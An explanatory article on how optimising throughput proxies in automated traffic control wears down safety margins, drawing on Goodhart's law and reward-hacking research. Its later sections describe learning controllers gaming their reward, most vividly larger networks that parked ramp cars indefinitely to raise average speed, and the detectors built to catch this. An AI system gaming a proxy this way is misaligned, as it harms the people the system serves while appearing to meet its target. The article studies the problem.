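# How throughput targets erode safety margins in automated traffic control

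## What automated traffic control optimises and what keeps it safe

Automated traffic control uses sensors and software to direct vehicles or aircraft without a person deciding each step. The software may time the lights at a junction, post the speed limit on a freeway, drive a car, or work out how far apart arriving aircraft should fly. Engineers usually tune it to a number that is easy to measure, such as vehicles per hour, average speed or delay. This number is a proxy metric, a stand-in for the true objective, which is everything the designers want from the system, measurable or not, including that nobody gets hurt.

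Much of the safety in these systems comes from spare time and distance. A signal shows red in every direction for a second or two before the next green, and a car stays further behind the one in front than it usually needs to. Settings like these that the system or its operators can change are called operating parameters. Designers give many of them a safety limit, a value that the parameter must not pass. The safety margin is the distance between where the system runs and where harm becomes likely. Spare time and distance lower throughput (the number of vehicles or aircraft that get through per hour), so a process that optimises hard for throughput will tend to reduce them. Drift is a lasting movement of parameters, limits or behaviour away from what the designers intended for safety.

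### Four kinds of control

| Kind of control | Number it usually optimises | Margin that protects people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive traffic signals | Delay, stops, throughput | Clearance time; pedestrian crossing time |
| Variable speed limits | Travel time, flow through a bottleneck | Size of the speed drop from one sign to the next |
| Automated vehicles | Progress, average speed | Time gap to the vehicle ahead |
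| Air traffic spacing tools | Landings per hour | Separation between aircraft |

An ordinary traffic signal runs to a timetable, while an adaptive one measures the traffic and keeps adjusting the length and timing of its greens. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) lists several adaptive systems on the market, including SCOOT and SCATS. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals*, the technology helps manage throughput, improve travel time, and reduce delay and fuel use. FHWA's 2013 *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* lists "Maximize Throughput" as an objective, along with smooth flow, queue management and "access equity", or how the junction divides green time among traffic movements. The measures FHWA proposes for checking these objectives include travel times, stops and queue lengths, but not counts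 of crashes or near misses.

Safety depends mainly on the changeover between greens. Clearance time is the yellow plus the all-red seconds after it, and the yellow has to give a driver who is too close to stop enough time to reach the stop line. A car travelling at 45 mph (66 feet per second) needs 66 + 66²/20, or about 284 feet, to stop if its driver reacts in one second and brakes at 10 feet per second squared. A driver any closer has to carry on, and covering 284 feet at that speed takes 4.3 seconds, so the yellow should last about that long. If it lasts only three seconds, anyone between 198 and 284 feet away when the light turns yellow can neither stop in time nor reach the line before red.

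Wisconsin's edition of the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the American rulebook for signs and signals, recommends a yellow of 3 to 6 seconds and forbids controllers to vary it from cycle to cycle within a timing plan. Controllers may extend the all-red interval for one cycle when a detector predicts that someone is about to run the light, but they may not shorten it except in one left-turn sequence. Pedestrians should have enough time to finish crossing at 3.5 feet per second, which is 20 seconds for a 70-foot road, after a walk signal that normally lasts at least 7 seconds. Three or four cars waiting on the side street need far less than those 27 seconds, so if the controller is scored only on vehicle delay, the extra time only worsens its score.

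Variable speed limits are shown on electronic signs, which lower the posted limit ahead of a queue or in bad weather. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Active Traffic Management* (2026) describes their purpose as reducing differences in speed, improving safety and making secondary crashes less likely. Operators also use them to increase capacity. Georgia installed its signs partly to increase throughput, and in *Freeway Traffic Control Using Variable Speed Limits* (2011), Lu, Nowakowski and colleagues set out to define the vehicle speeds that would maximise flow through a bottleneck.

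The variable speed limit system on I-95 in Virginia keeps a safety margin by lowering the limit by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach congestion (Cho, Robartes and Fontaine, 2025, *Operational and Safety Effects of the I–95 Variable Speed Limit System*). A driver who met a 30 mph sign straight after a 70 mph one might brake hard in front of someone who had not yet seen the lower limit.

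An automated vehicle sets its own speed and following distance. Its time gap is the number of seconds between the rear of the vehicle ahead passing a point and its own front reaching that point. At 60 mph, a gap of 1.5 seconds is 132 feet, and the vehicle needs that room because it starts braking later than the one ahead. Near busy airports, air traffic spacing tools calculate how far apart arriving aircraft should be and show the result to the controller. The separation allows for position errors and slow reactions, and it keeps each aircraft out of the turbulent wake of the one in front.

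### Why delay steers the system and crashes do not

The detectors on the Virginia corridor log about a million vehicle records a day. The algorithm groups them into 30-second intervals and can post new speed limits every minute. For adaptive signals, FHWA considers five-minute summaries sufficient for comparing throughput. Vehicle tracking and roadside sensors measure delay, the extra time a trip takes compared with travelling at free-flow speed, almost as quickly. An engineer who changes a signal plan in the morning can measure its effect on throughput and delay by the afternoon.

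Crash data accumulate far more slowly. In the first year of the Virginia system, Cho and colleagues counted 23 per cent more crashes on Fridays, or about one extra crash every four Fridays. That works out to a rise from roughly 57 Friday crashes a year to 70. Counts of that size vary by seven or eight through chance alone, so even a full year of data from a 15-mile road with more than 50,000 vehicles a day is not enough to tell whether Fridays became more dangerous.

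The encouraging results are just as uncertain. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports 13 per cent fewer fatal and injury crashes on the same corridor, based on one year of data before the change and one year after. Cho and colleagues attribute most of the system's estimated benefit to safety, but they call the estimate "very preliminary" and recommend a new assessment once three years of data exist. For adaptive signals, the U.S. Department of Transportation cites a fall in crash frequency on 9 of 11 corridors in South Carolina, but this figure comes from a crash prediction model.

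Crashes are so rare that an optimiser based on them would get a usable score only every few years. Designers therefore commonly have it optimise delay or speed, and rely on limits to keep traffic safe.

### Reinforcement learning

Engineers write the rules for many traffic controllers, but in reinforcement learning they define a score and a program finds the rules by trial and error. These rules are called the policy, which maps what the controller observes to an action. The reward is the number the program receives after each action. During training, the program runs its current policy, adds up the rewards, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely, repeating this many times. Because early policies control traffic badly, training usually happens in a simulator.

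A real case is the variable speed limit system on I-24 near Nashville, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, present as the first field deployment of its kind. Each sign has a controller, and all the controllers share one policy. A controller observes the speed and occupancy (how much of the time vehicles cover the sensor) at its own sensor and the next one upstream, plus the limit that the next sign downstream is about to show. It then picks 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The reward has three parts:

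r = w_a·r_a + w_s·r_s + w_m·r_m

The adaptability term r_a penalises a high speed limit in congested traffic, the safety term r_s favours a smooth slowdown towards the back of a queue, and the mobility term r_m favours high limits when traffic allows. The designers choose the weights w. The team trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight controllers and a busy on-ramp, where a queue formed and then cleared over two hours of traffic. They tested it on a simulated 17-mile corridor, and in March 2024 began using it to control 67 real signs.

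The reward is a weighted sum, so a policy can raise its score by giving up a little safety for a larger gain in mobility. Zhang and colleagues designed the safety term to encourage steps of no more than 10 mph, but they recognised that the policy might still break that rule, so they also enforced it outside the reward. If the next sign downstream will show 40, the software removes 60 and 70 from the list before the policy picks. With this and several other guards in place, up to 98 per cent of the policy's choices took effect unchanged. The team reports a 26 per cent lower crash rate for the corridor. That figure is preliminary and comes from a before-and-after comparison of the whole sign system, so it does not show how much the learning contributed.

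### Goodhart's law and the three forms of drift

Goodhart's law describes a general problem with proxy metrics. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

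*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, applied the law to driving in 2021. It lists what a full account of good driving would cover: progress, time, collisions, obedience to traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. Of the 19 papers it reviewed, 13 clearly rewarded some habit that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. One penalised lane changes, which discourages the car from moving over even when it should make way for a pedestrian or an erratic driver. Researchers call it reward hacking when a learning system raises its reward in a way that makes it do worse on the true objective.

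In traffic, throughput and safety can improve together for quite a while. Clearing a queue reduces delay and also removes a place where rear-end crashes happen. Georgia's signs, meant in part to raise throughput, were associated with an estimated 29 per cent fewer crashes. The two goals conflict once the easy improvements have been made and the remaining delay comes from the safety margins themselves.

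The result can take three forms. The simplest is that a parameter moves to its limit. Suppose the designers of an automated car permit time gaps as short as 1 second but expect it to keep a gap of about 2 seconds most of the time. Tuning for throughput then keeps the gap at 1 second. The car breaks no rule, but it now normally drives at a gap the designers meant only for brief moments.

Sometimes people relax the limit itself. Wisconsin DOT forbids shortening the all-red from one cycle to the next within a timing plan, but allows different values in different plans at the same junction. An agency under pressure over delay could write a rush-hour plan with a shorter all-red, provided its engineers could justify the figure, and the controller would then comply with the new value. Some limits are also only recommendations. The manual's walking speed of 3.5 feet per second is a "should", whereas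 its ban on varying the yellow is a "shall".

A controller's behaviour can also change in ways that no limit covers. A signal might have firm minimums for yellow, all-red and walking time, but no maximum for how long a side street may wait. A controller that minimises average delay could then hold three cars at red for several minutes while hundreds pass on the main road. Some of those drivers will eventually go through the red. Average delay would still be very low, and a log of limit violations would be empty, as it would be for the car at 1 second or the junction with its new plan.

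A smaller margin is not always a mistake, though. Designers choose margins under uncertainty and can make them larger than safety needs, or even large enough to do harm. FHWA's *Yellow Change Intervals* warns that too long a yellow encourages drivers to treat it as more green and run the red on purpose. FHWA credits appropriate timing with 36 to 50 per cent less red-light running and 8 to 14 per cent fewer crashes, and where the yellow is too long, that means shortening it. Wisconsin DOT lets engineers assume a walking speed of up to 4 feet per second where pedestrians can hold down the button to request extra time. On the 70-foot road, that cuts the crossing allowance from 20 seconds to 17.5, and slower walkers can still get the longer one. Air traffic authorities have also deliberately reduced the separation between aircraft, with monitoring.

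## Why maximising throughput uses up the safety margin

Every hour has 3,600 seconds, and each car that passes a point on a lane uses some of them. The car takes L/v seconds to pass its own length, where L is that length in metres and v its speed in metres per second. The point then stays empty for the time gap, T, until the next car arrives. The flow in vehicles per hour is therefore

flow = 3600/(T + L/v)

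For cars 5 metres long at 25 m/s (56 mph), L/v is only 0.2 seconds, so nearly all of the hour goes on gaps.

| Time gap | Vehicles per hour | What a tenth of a second is worth at that gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 s | 1,636 | 74 vehicles per hour |
| 1.5 s | 2,118 | 125 |
| 1.0 s | 3,000 | 250 |
| 0.5 s | 5,143 | 735 |

Cutting the gap between cars from 2.0 seconds to 1.0 raises the flow by 83 per cent without any new road. Traffic models already assume gaps this short. *Potentials and Implications of Dedicated Highway Lanes for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) uses a gap of 1.8 seconds for conventional cars and 0.5 to 1 second for automated ones, "depending on level of comfort". Aircraft face the same trade-off. In *SkyGrid* (2024), a study of automated intersections in the air, widening the guard band around each group of aircraft from 5 to 30 per cent of a segment's length lowered the flow.

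### How much gap a car needs

Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as it can. It travels v²/(2b_leader) metres before it stops, where b_leader is its deceleration. The car behind carries on at full speed for its reaction time r, then brakes at b_follower. To avoid a collision it needs a gap of at least

v·r + v²/(2b_follower) − v²/(2b_leader)

With a reaction time of 1 second and both cars braking at 6 m/s², the two braking distances cancel out and the minimum gap is 25 metres, or 1.0 seconds, which leaves the cars bumper to bumper when they stop. If the follower manages only 5 m/s², perhaps because its tyres are worn, it needs 35.4 metres, or 1.42 seconds. A lane at that gap carries 2,227 vehicles an hour, so 773 of the 3,000 carried at 1.0 seconds depend on every car braking equally well. A car with the weaker brakes that keeps to 1.0 seconds will hit the car in front about four seconds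 after the front car starts to brake, at a closing speed of 9 m/s (20 mph).

Other assumptions change the result just as much. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules meant to keep an automated car from causing a crash. Its distance formula, given in full in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), also accounts for the following car accelerating during its reaction time. If that car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a one-second reaction time, the car with weaker brakes needs a gap of 46.8 metres, or 1.87 seconds, and the lane carries about 1,740 vehicles an hour.

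At the other extreme, *Emerging cooperation on the road by myopic local interactions* (2022) derives a gap of 3.5 metres at 35 m/s from a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. That gap doesn't allow for unequal braking, which would add 20 metres if the car in front braked at 6 m/s² and the car behind at 5 m/s².

Wang and Wei (2018), in *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose calculating a road's capacity by counting only the vehicles that keep a safe distance. They find that even very small errors in a car's perception can change that capacity a great deal. They expect a good perception system to be accurate to within 5 per cent. In the example above, a follower that brakes 5 per cent less hard than the leader needs 27.7 metres instead of 25.

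The safe gap also depends on how engineers have tuned the controller. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025) simulated a line of cars that coordinate by radio and lose seven messages in a row. With one pair of control parameters, the cars crashed at time gaps below 0.675 seconds, and with another pair, they crashed below 0.75 seconds. A gap of 0.7 seconds is therefore safe with the first pair but not the second, even though neither parameter sets the gap.

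### The best setting lies on the limit

Suppose the designers set a minimum gap of 1.0 seconds between vehicles and ask for the highest flow. Flow rises with every cut in the gap, so a gap of 1.1 seconds carries more vehicles than one of 1.2, and the best permitted setting is the limit itself. A thorough search will find that setting whether an engineer does it by hand or a learning program does it by trial and error.

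In economics, a constraint's shadow price is the amount by which the best achievable score would rise if the constraint were relaxed slightly. For the time gap it is 3600/(T + L/v)², which at 1.0 seconds is 2,500 vehicles an hour per second of gap. An agency with a limit of 1.0 seconds could therefore gain about 250 vehicles an hour by cutting the limit by a tenth of a second, and anyone under pressure over congestion can work out that figure. The shadow price also rises as the limit falls, so an agency that relaxes its limit from 1.5 seconds to 1.0 doubles the gain from cutting the next tenth.

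Running exactly on a limit leaves no room for fluctuations. A car that aims for the minimum gap of 1.0 seconds and varies by a tenth of a second either way spends about half its time below the minimum. Process plants avoid this by keeping their set-points (the values a controller aims for) away from their limits.

A controller can also raise throughput by changing a variable that the limit does not cover. Suppose the designers calculated the 1.42-second time gap for a speed of 25 m/s and wrote it down as a fixed number. If nothing else caps the speed, the controller can raise the flow from 2,227 to 2,308 vehicles an hour by increasing the speed to 35 m/s and keeping the same gap. At that speed the car with weaker brakes needs a gap of 1.58 seconds, so it follows too closely to stop in time even though it complies with the limit.

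### Choosing the fastest setting that passes

Engineers can test each setting for safety before they use it, but the more unsafe settings they test, the more likely it is that at least one will pass. Suppose 20 settings are unsafe and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If these settings are unsafe because their gaps are short, they also have higher throughput than the safe ones. An optimiser that ranks the passing settings by throughput will then choose an unsafe one 64 per cent of the time, even though the test catches 95 per cent of unsafe settings.

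The 64 per cent figure assumes that the results for the 20 settings are independent. Settings that differ by a hundredth of a second will tend to pass or fail together, and if all 20 did, the chance would fall back to 5 per cent.

A 5 per cent chance of passing an unsafe system is optimistic for tests that wait for crashes to happen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a system with a small probability p of crashing per hour has at least a 13.5 per cent chance of completing 1/p hours of testing without a crash, and for small p the chance is about 37 per cent. Reducing it to 5 per cent takes roughly 3/p hours. If 20 independent unsafe candidates are tested, keeping the chance that any of them passes to 5 per cent takes about 6/p hours each. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate of fatal crashes at one per million hours of driving, which makes 1/p hours equivalent to 30 million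 miles. They also argue that testing must start again after any change to the planning software, and an optimiser may make thousands of changes.

### Flow becomes unstable near capacity

The calculations so far are for cars driving at a steady speed. In real traffic, someone slows down, the next driver reacts late and has to brake harder, and so on down the line. A line of cars is string stable if these disturbances shrink as they travel backwards, and string unstable if they grow. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) reviews the evidence on string stability under adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set gap behind the one in front. In one simple model, a line is string stable only if the time gap is at least twice the relaxation time, a measure of how slowly a car adjusts its speed. Cars with a relaxation time of 0.7 seconds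 would be stable at a gap of 1.5 seconds and unstable at 1.0.

Commercial systems do poorly by this measure. In an eight-car test by Gunter and colleagues, which the review describes, a disturbance of 6 mph grew to 19 mph by the end of the line, and the last car slowed below the minimum speed at which its cruise control works. If the growth was even, each car slowed by about 18 per cent more than the one in front.

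Longer gaps help, but they may not be enough. Models fitted to commercial cars in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) had effective time gaps between 0.54 and 2.05 seconds and were unstable at both the shortest and longest settings. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to slow responses, which manufacturers accept in exchange for a comfortable ride. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), an example line of cars is unstable with gaps of 0.75 seconds but stable with gaps of 3.2 seconds. At 25 m/s, a lane with the longer gap would carry only 1,059 vehicles an hour.

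Instability makes the two-car stopping formula underestimate the gap needed in a long line. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) points out that delays accumulate along the line, so the first follower may stop in time while one further back does not. In a field test that Korbmacher and colleagues cite, seven cars with cruise control drove almost 500 km on public roads, and lines of more than three or four cars became unstable enough to risk a collision.

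Disturbances that keep growing end in stop-and-go traffic. Sugiyama and colleagues showed this in 2008 with 22 cars on a circular track, where a jam formed without a bottleneck or accident. On a busy road, a single lane change can trigger a jam, according to *Lane-free Artificial-Fluid Concept for Vehicular Traffic* (2019). Jams sharply reduce throughput. At 5 m/s a car takes one second to pass its own length, so a lane with 1.0-second gaps carries 1,800 vehicles an hour, down from 3,000.

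That loss would push an optimiser back towards longer gaps only if jams were very frequent. On these figures, the lane would have to be jammed nearly three-quarters of the time before its average flow dropped below the 2,118 of a lane that runs smoothly at 1.5 seconds.

### Attributes left out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general version of the result that the best setting lies on the limit. In its model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a resource constraint prevents them all from being high at once. The optimiser's objective counts only some of the attributes. On the lane, the attributes are throughput and the time gap, and the limited resource is the 3,600 seconds in an hour.

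Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimiser could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resource to increase an attribute in the objective, so the optimisation would not have converged. They note that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Ending up at the minimum may be acceptable if it is a well-chosen safety limit.

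A second theorem shows that the optimiser will end up below any given level of welfare, however low, if some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. The theorem applies when pushing any attribute far enough leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns will often ensure. Omitting the waiting time on a side street, which has no maximum, can therefore do much more damage than omitting a time gap that cannot fall below 1.5 seconds.

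Their worked example is a system that ranks online content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement, and diversity and well-being can fall to zero, the first two rise to about 7.1 each and the total drops to 14.1. In the simulation, overall welfare rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

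That early rise matters in practice because the theorems apply to an optimiser that keeps going until it cannot improve the proxy any further. An engineer who retimes a few signals and stops may well leave everyone better off.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, comes out in opposite orders:

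J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Throughput is a hackable reward if a policy can earn more of it on average while producing a result the designers like less. This happens if the designers would rather have cars 1.5 seconds apart than 1.0, because the shorter gap lets more cars through. In a highway-merging experiment, a learning controller produced this kind of reversal between the reward and what the designers wanted.

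Some rewards can leave out part of a task without becoming hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe, because no plan can score higher on it while cleaning fewer rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, an omission is harmless when everything left out matters no more, combined, than any single thing left in. A traffic reward that leaves out crashes falls far short of that condition.

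Their main theorem covers controllers that can vary the probabilities of their actions continuously, even within a narrow range. For these, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. They also show that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, although it need not be throughput. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this second result, which fails when the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each situation) all lie on a single line.

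The same work extends the idea to simulators, where most traffic controllers learn. Even with a perfect reward, an inaccurate simulator can rank the worse of two policies higher, and this is essentially unavoidable when there are many possible policies. Limiting the number of policies protects less against an inaccurate simulator than against a bad reward.

Being hackable only means that a bad pair of policies exists, whether or not training ever reaches it, and Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition, used by Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts with a reference policy, whose behaviour is already known, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy does worse on the true reward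 than the reference policy. If the reference policy keeps cars 1.5 seconds apart, the test is whether the road is worse off after tuning than before.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can stop it from tracking the goal, and each has a counterpart in road traffic.

Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect in which the highest-scoring settings tend to have been lucky, because a test score reflects both real safety and luck. This happens with any inexact measure, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the damage depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. Too much optimisation is merely useless if such differences are rare enough, but it can do harm if they are common.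 Traffic is probably closer to the harmful case, since a shorter gap saves each driver very little time and a rare pile-up kills people.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves a system outside the range where the original relationship was observed. The relationship can fail there because the model was always too simple. For example, whether a follower brakes at 5 or 6 m/s² hardly matters at a gap of 2.0 seconds, but at 1.0 seconds it determines whether there is a crash. The relationship can also fail because the system itself changes, as when smooth flow turns into stop-and-go traffic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes abruptly as optimisation gets stronger.

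Causal Goodhart occurs when a system acts on a measure that correlates with its goal but does not cause it. Suppose fast roads have few crashes because light traffic allows higher speeds and also reduces crashes. A controller that raises speeds by closing the gaps between vehicles does not make traffic lighter, so we should not expect fewer crashes.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. A supplier who knows which scenarios a regulator will run can tune a car to pass those scenarios and few others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn of this "overfitting" in scenario tests, although it can also happen unintentionally.

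### When the argument fails

The argument above assumes that shrinking the margin raises throughput, which is not true on a quiet road. If demand is only 1,000 vehicles an hour, the lane can already carry them all with a gap of 2.0 seconds, so the shadow price is zero. The pressure to shrink the margin returns at rush hour, when a crash would involve more cars.

Safety and throughput can also improve together. In a 2018 experiment by Stern and colleagues, which Korbmacher and colleagues describe, 21 cars on a circular track developed stop-and-go waves. When one car switched to automatic control with a long gap, the traffic became noticeably smoother. Better equipment can help both. If the car with weaker brakes reacted in half a second, its safe gap would fall from 1.42 seconds to 0.92, and the lane could safely carry about 3,200 vehicles an hour.

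*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019) estimates that gentle automatic braking, applied early, could prevent roughly 99 per cent of front-to-rear crashes while sustaining throughput. It compares this with measures such as speed bumps, which slow everyone down. But on a lane where cars follow at 1.0 seconds and need 1.42, the same system would have to widen the gaps, reducing the flow from 3,000 to 2,227 vehicles per hour.

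Crashes block roads, so an optimiser that maximises only throughput still has some incentive to prevent them, but the incentive is weak. A crash that closes the lane for an hour reduces throughput by 3,000 vehicles. Cutting the gap from 1.5 seconds to 1.0 lets 882 more vehicles through every hour, enough to make up for one such crash every three and a half hours. The shorter gap therefore raises total throughput on any road where it causes fewer extra crashes than that.

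The remaining exception is a margin protected by an objective that penalises lost safety as heavily as the designers think it should. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the true optimum is the point where shifting a little of the resource between attributes gains nothing. They show that a designer can reach it by repeatedly updating the proxy, provided that the optimiser holds every attribute outside the current proxy constant at each step and that returns diminish in the right way. On a lane, returns do not diminish, because each tenth of a second cut from the gap adds more throughput than the last.

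Suppose designers want cars to settle at a gap of 1.5 seconds. At that gap, a tenth of a second is worth about 125 vehicles an hour, so they add 125 points to the score for every tenth of a second of gap. The total score is 3,993 at 1.5 seconds but 4,250 at 1.0 seconds, so the optimiser goes to the limit even though the weight was correct at the intended setting. To hold the gap at 1.5 seconds, the penalty for each tenth of a second removed must rise as the gap shrinks, and rise faster than the throughput gained. The real harm from crashes may well follow such a curve. To draw it, engineers would need to know the crash rate at 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 seconds, and on I-95 in Virginia a full year of data was not enough to establish whether a 23 per cent rise was real.

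## A learning controller told to raise average speed

Crashes on real roads are too rare to show how a controller's safety changes as its throughput rises. In a simulator, researchers can define a true objective, train a controller on a proxy for it, and score every run on both. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with cars merging from a ramp onto a highway. Three later groups have tested remedies on the same task.

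### The merging task

Pan and colleagues used Flow, an extension of the traffic simulator SUMO for training learning controllers. Most of the simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which each car goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the one in front. A reinforcement learning policy drives the rest. It sets each car's acceleration using only the position and speed of that car and of the cars immediately ahead and behind.

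The true objective is to keep everyone's commute short and acceleration low, where acceleration stands in for carbon emissions. Pan and colleagues wrote four proxies for this objective and trained policies on each. Some runs used a second road layout, a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then one.

| Proxy | How it differs from the true objective | Did the true score fall? |
| --- | --- | --- |
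| Penalises acceleration too lightly | Wrong weight | No |
| Penalises lane changes too lightly | Wrong weight | Yes, abruptly |
| Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Different quantity | Yes, abruptly |
| Counts speed only near the merge | Covers part of the road | Yes, abruptly |

For each proxy, Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of many sizes. Across all the study's tasks, which also included pandemic policy and insulin dosing, the largest network had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks generally scored higher on the proxy, but on three of the four traffic proxies they scored lower on the true objective. The drop came suddenly at a particular size, together with a visible change in how the cars drove, and the researchers call this a phase transition. An engineer who had tested only networks below that size would have had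 little warning of the drop.

In another traffic test, Pan and colleagues kept the network size fixed and rounded the policy's accelerations to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. As they made the step smaller, which gave the policy finer control, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true score fell.

### Why the larger networks stopped the ramp cars

With average speed as the proxy, the smaller networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed traffic on the main road. The larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there. Traffic on the main road then didn't have to make room for merging cars, so it sped up. Because the cars on the main road greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, the average speed of all cars rose too.

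Suppose 30 cars each have 2 km to travel and 3 of them start on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, all 30 cars average 20 m/s and arrive after 100 seconds. If the ramp cars stop, the other 27 drive at 25 m/s and arrive after 80 seconds. While those 27 are driving, the average speed of all 30 cars is 22.5 m/s, even though three are stopped. But if the ramp cars are still waiting after ten minutes, the average time per car is already 132 seconds, and after an hour it is 432 seconds.

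Stopping a tenth of the cars raises the average speed whenever letting them merge would slow traffic by more than a tenth. A stopped car can't lower the average any further, because speed can't fall below zero, but its commute time has no maximum. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, this situation allows unlimited damage.

It is less clear why this took a larger network. Pan and colleagues describe larger networks as searching a wider range of policies, but braking to a halt is a simple manoeuvre, and a small network ought to be able to represent it. Perhaps the small networks could have stopped the cars and training never led them to do so, but the experiment does not settle this.

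### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues could see the failure because they had the true score. They also asked whether a detector could find it without that score, given one policy that people had checked and found acceptable.

Their detectors run the new policy in the simulator five times. Every ten steps, they compare the probabilities that the new policy and the trusted policy assign to possible accelerations in the situation the new policy has reached. Two of the detectors average this difference over the run, one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the other the Hellinger distance, both of which are zero when the probabilities match. A third detector subtracts the smallest Hellinger distance in the run from the largest.

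To test the detectors, one of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic by its true score and dropped the ambiguous ones, which makes the test easier than real use. The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and random guessing scores 50 per cent.

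On the average-speed proxy, the averaged Jensen–Shannon detector scored 52.7 per cent, the averaged Hellinger detector 55.4 per cent, and the range detector 71.4 per cent. The score is the share of pairs, each with one problematic and one acceptable policy, that a detector put in the right order. There were 7 problematic policies and 16 acceptable ones, which makes 112 pairs, and the range detector ordered 80 of them correctly. Even that result is weak evidence, because a detector that assigned its scores at random would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time, and this was the best of three attempts.

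The averaging detectors did better on other traffic tasks, scoring 88.9 per cent at the bottleneck. The range detector scored only 57.1 per cent when the proxy counted speed near the merge. An operator would therefore need to know already how a policy had gone wrong to know which detector to trust.

The results may be poor partly because distance from a trusted policy measures how unusual a policy is, and good policies can be unusual too. The trusted policy for the average-speed task was a tiny network with four hidden units. A policy that merged much more smoothly than the trusted one would also look suspicious.

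### Staying close to human driving

Designers can discourage unusual behaviour during training if it is hard to judge afterwards. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the observation that average speed is a sensible proxy as long as people drive normally. When everyone keeps moving, faster traffic means shorter trips. The proxy fails once a policy does things that human drivers hardly ever do, such as waiting on a ramp indefinitely.

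Their definition makes this precise. Take a reference policy, here one that imitates human driving, and record the proxy reward and the true reward at each moment. The proxy is r-correlated if

r = average of [(proxy − its mean)/its standard deviation] × [(true − its mean)/its standard deviation]

is greater than zero, with every average taken over the situations that the reference policy encounters. The two rewards may disagree by any amount in situations it never reaches. As before, reward hacking means doing worse on the true reward than the reference policy.

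Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation under human-like driving between average speed and the true reward, which rises as commutes get shorter. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation on the same task, the only negative one in their study, but they measured it on the policies they were training. Among runs where some cars may be parked on the ramp, those with the fastest traffic can also have the longest waits.

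The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure the gains in proxy and true reward over the reference policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. To calculate it, list every combination of situation and action. If the reference policy spends a share q of its time on one of them and the new policy spends a share p, add up p²/q over the whole list and subtract 1.

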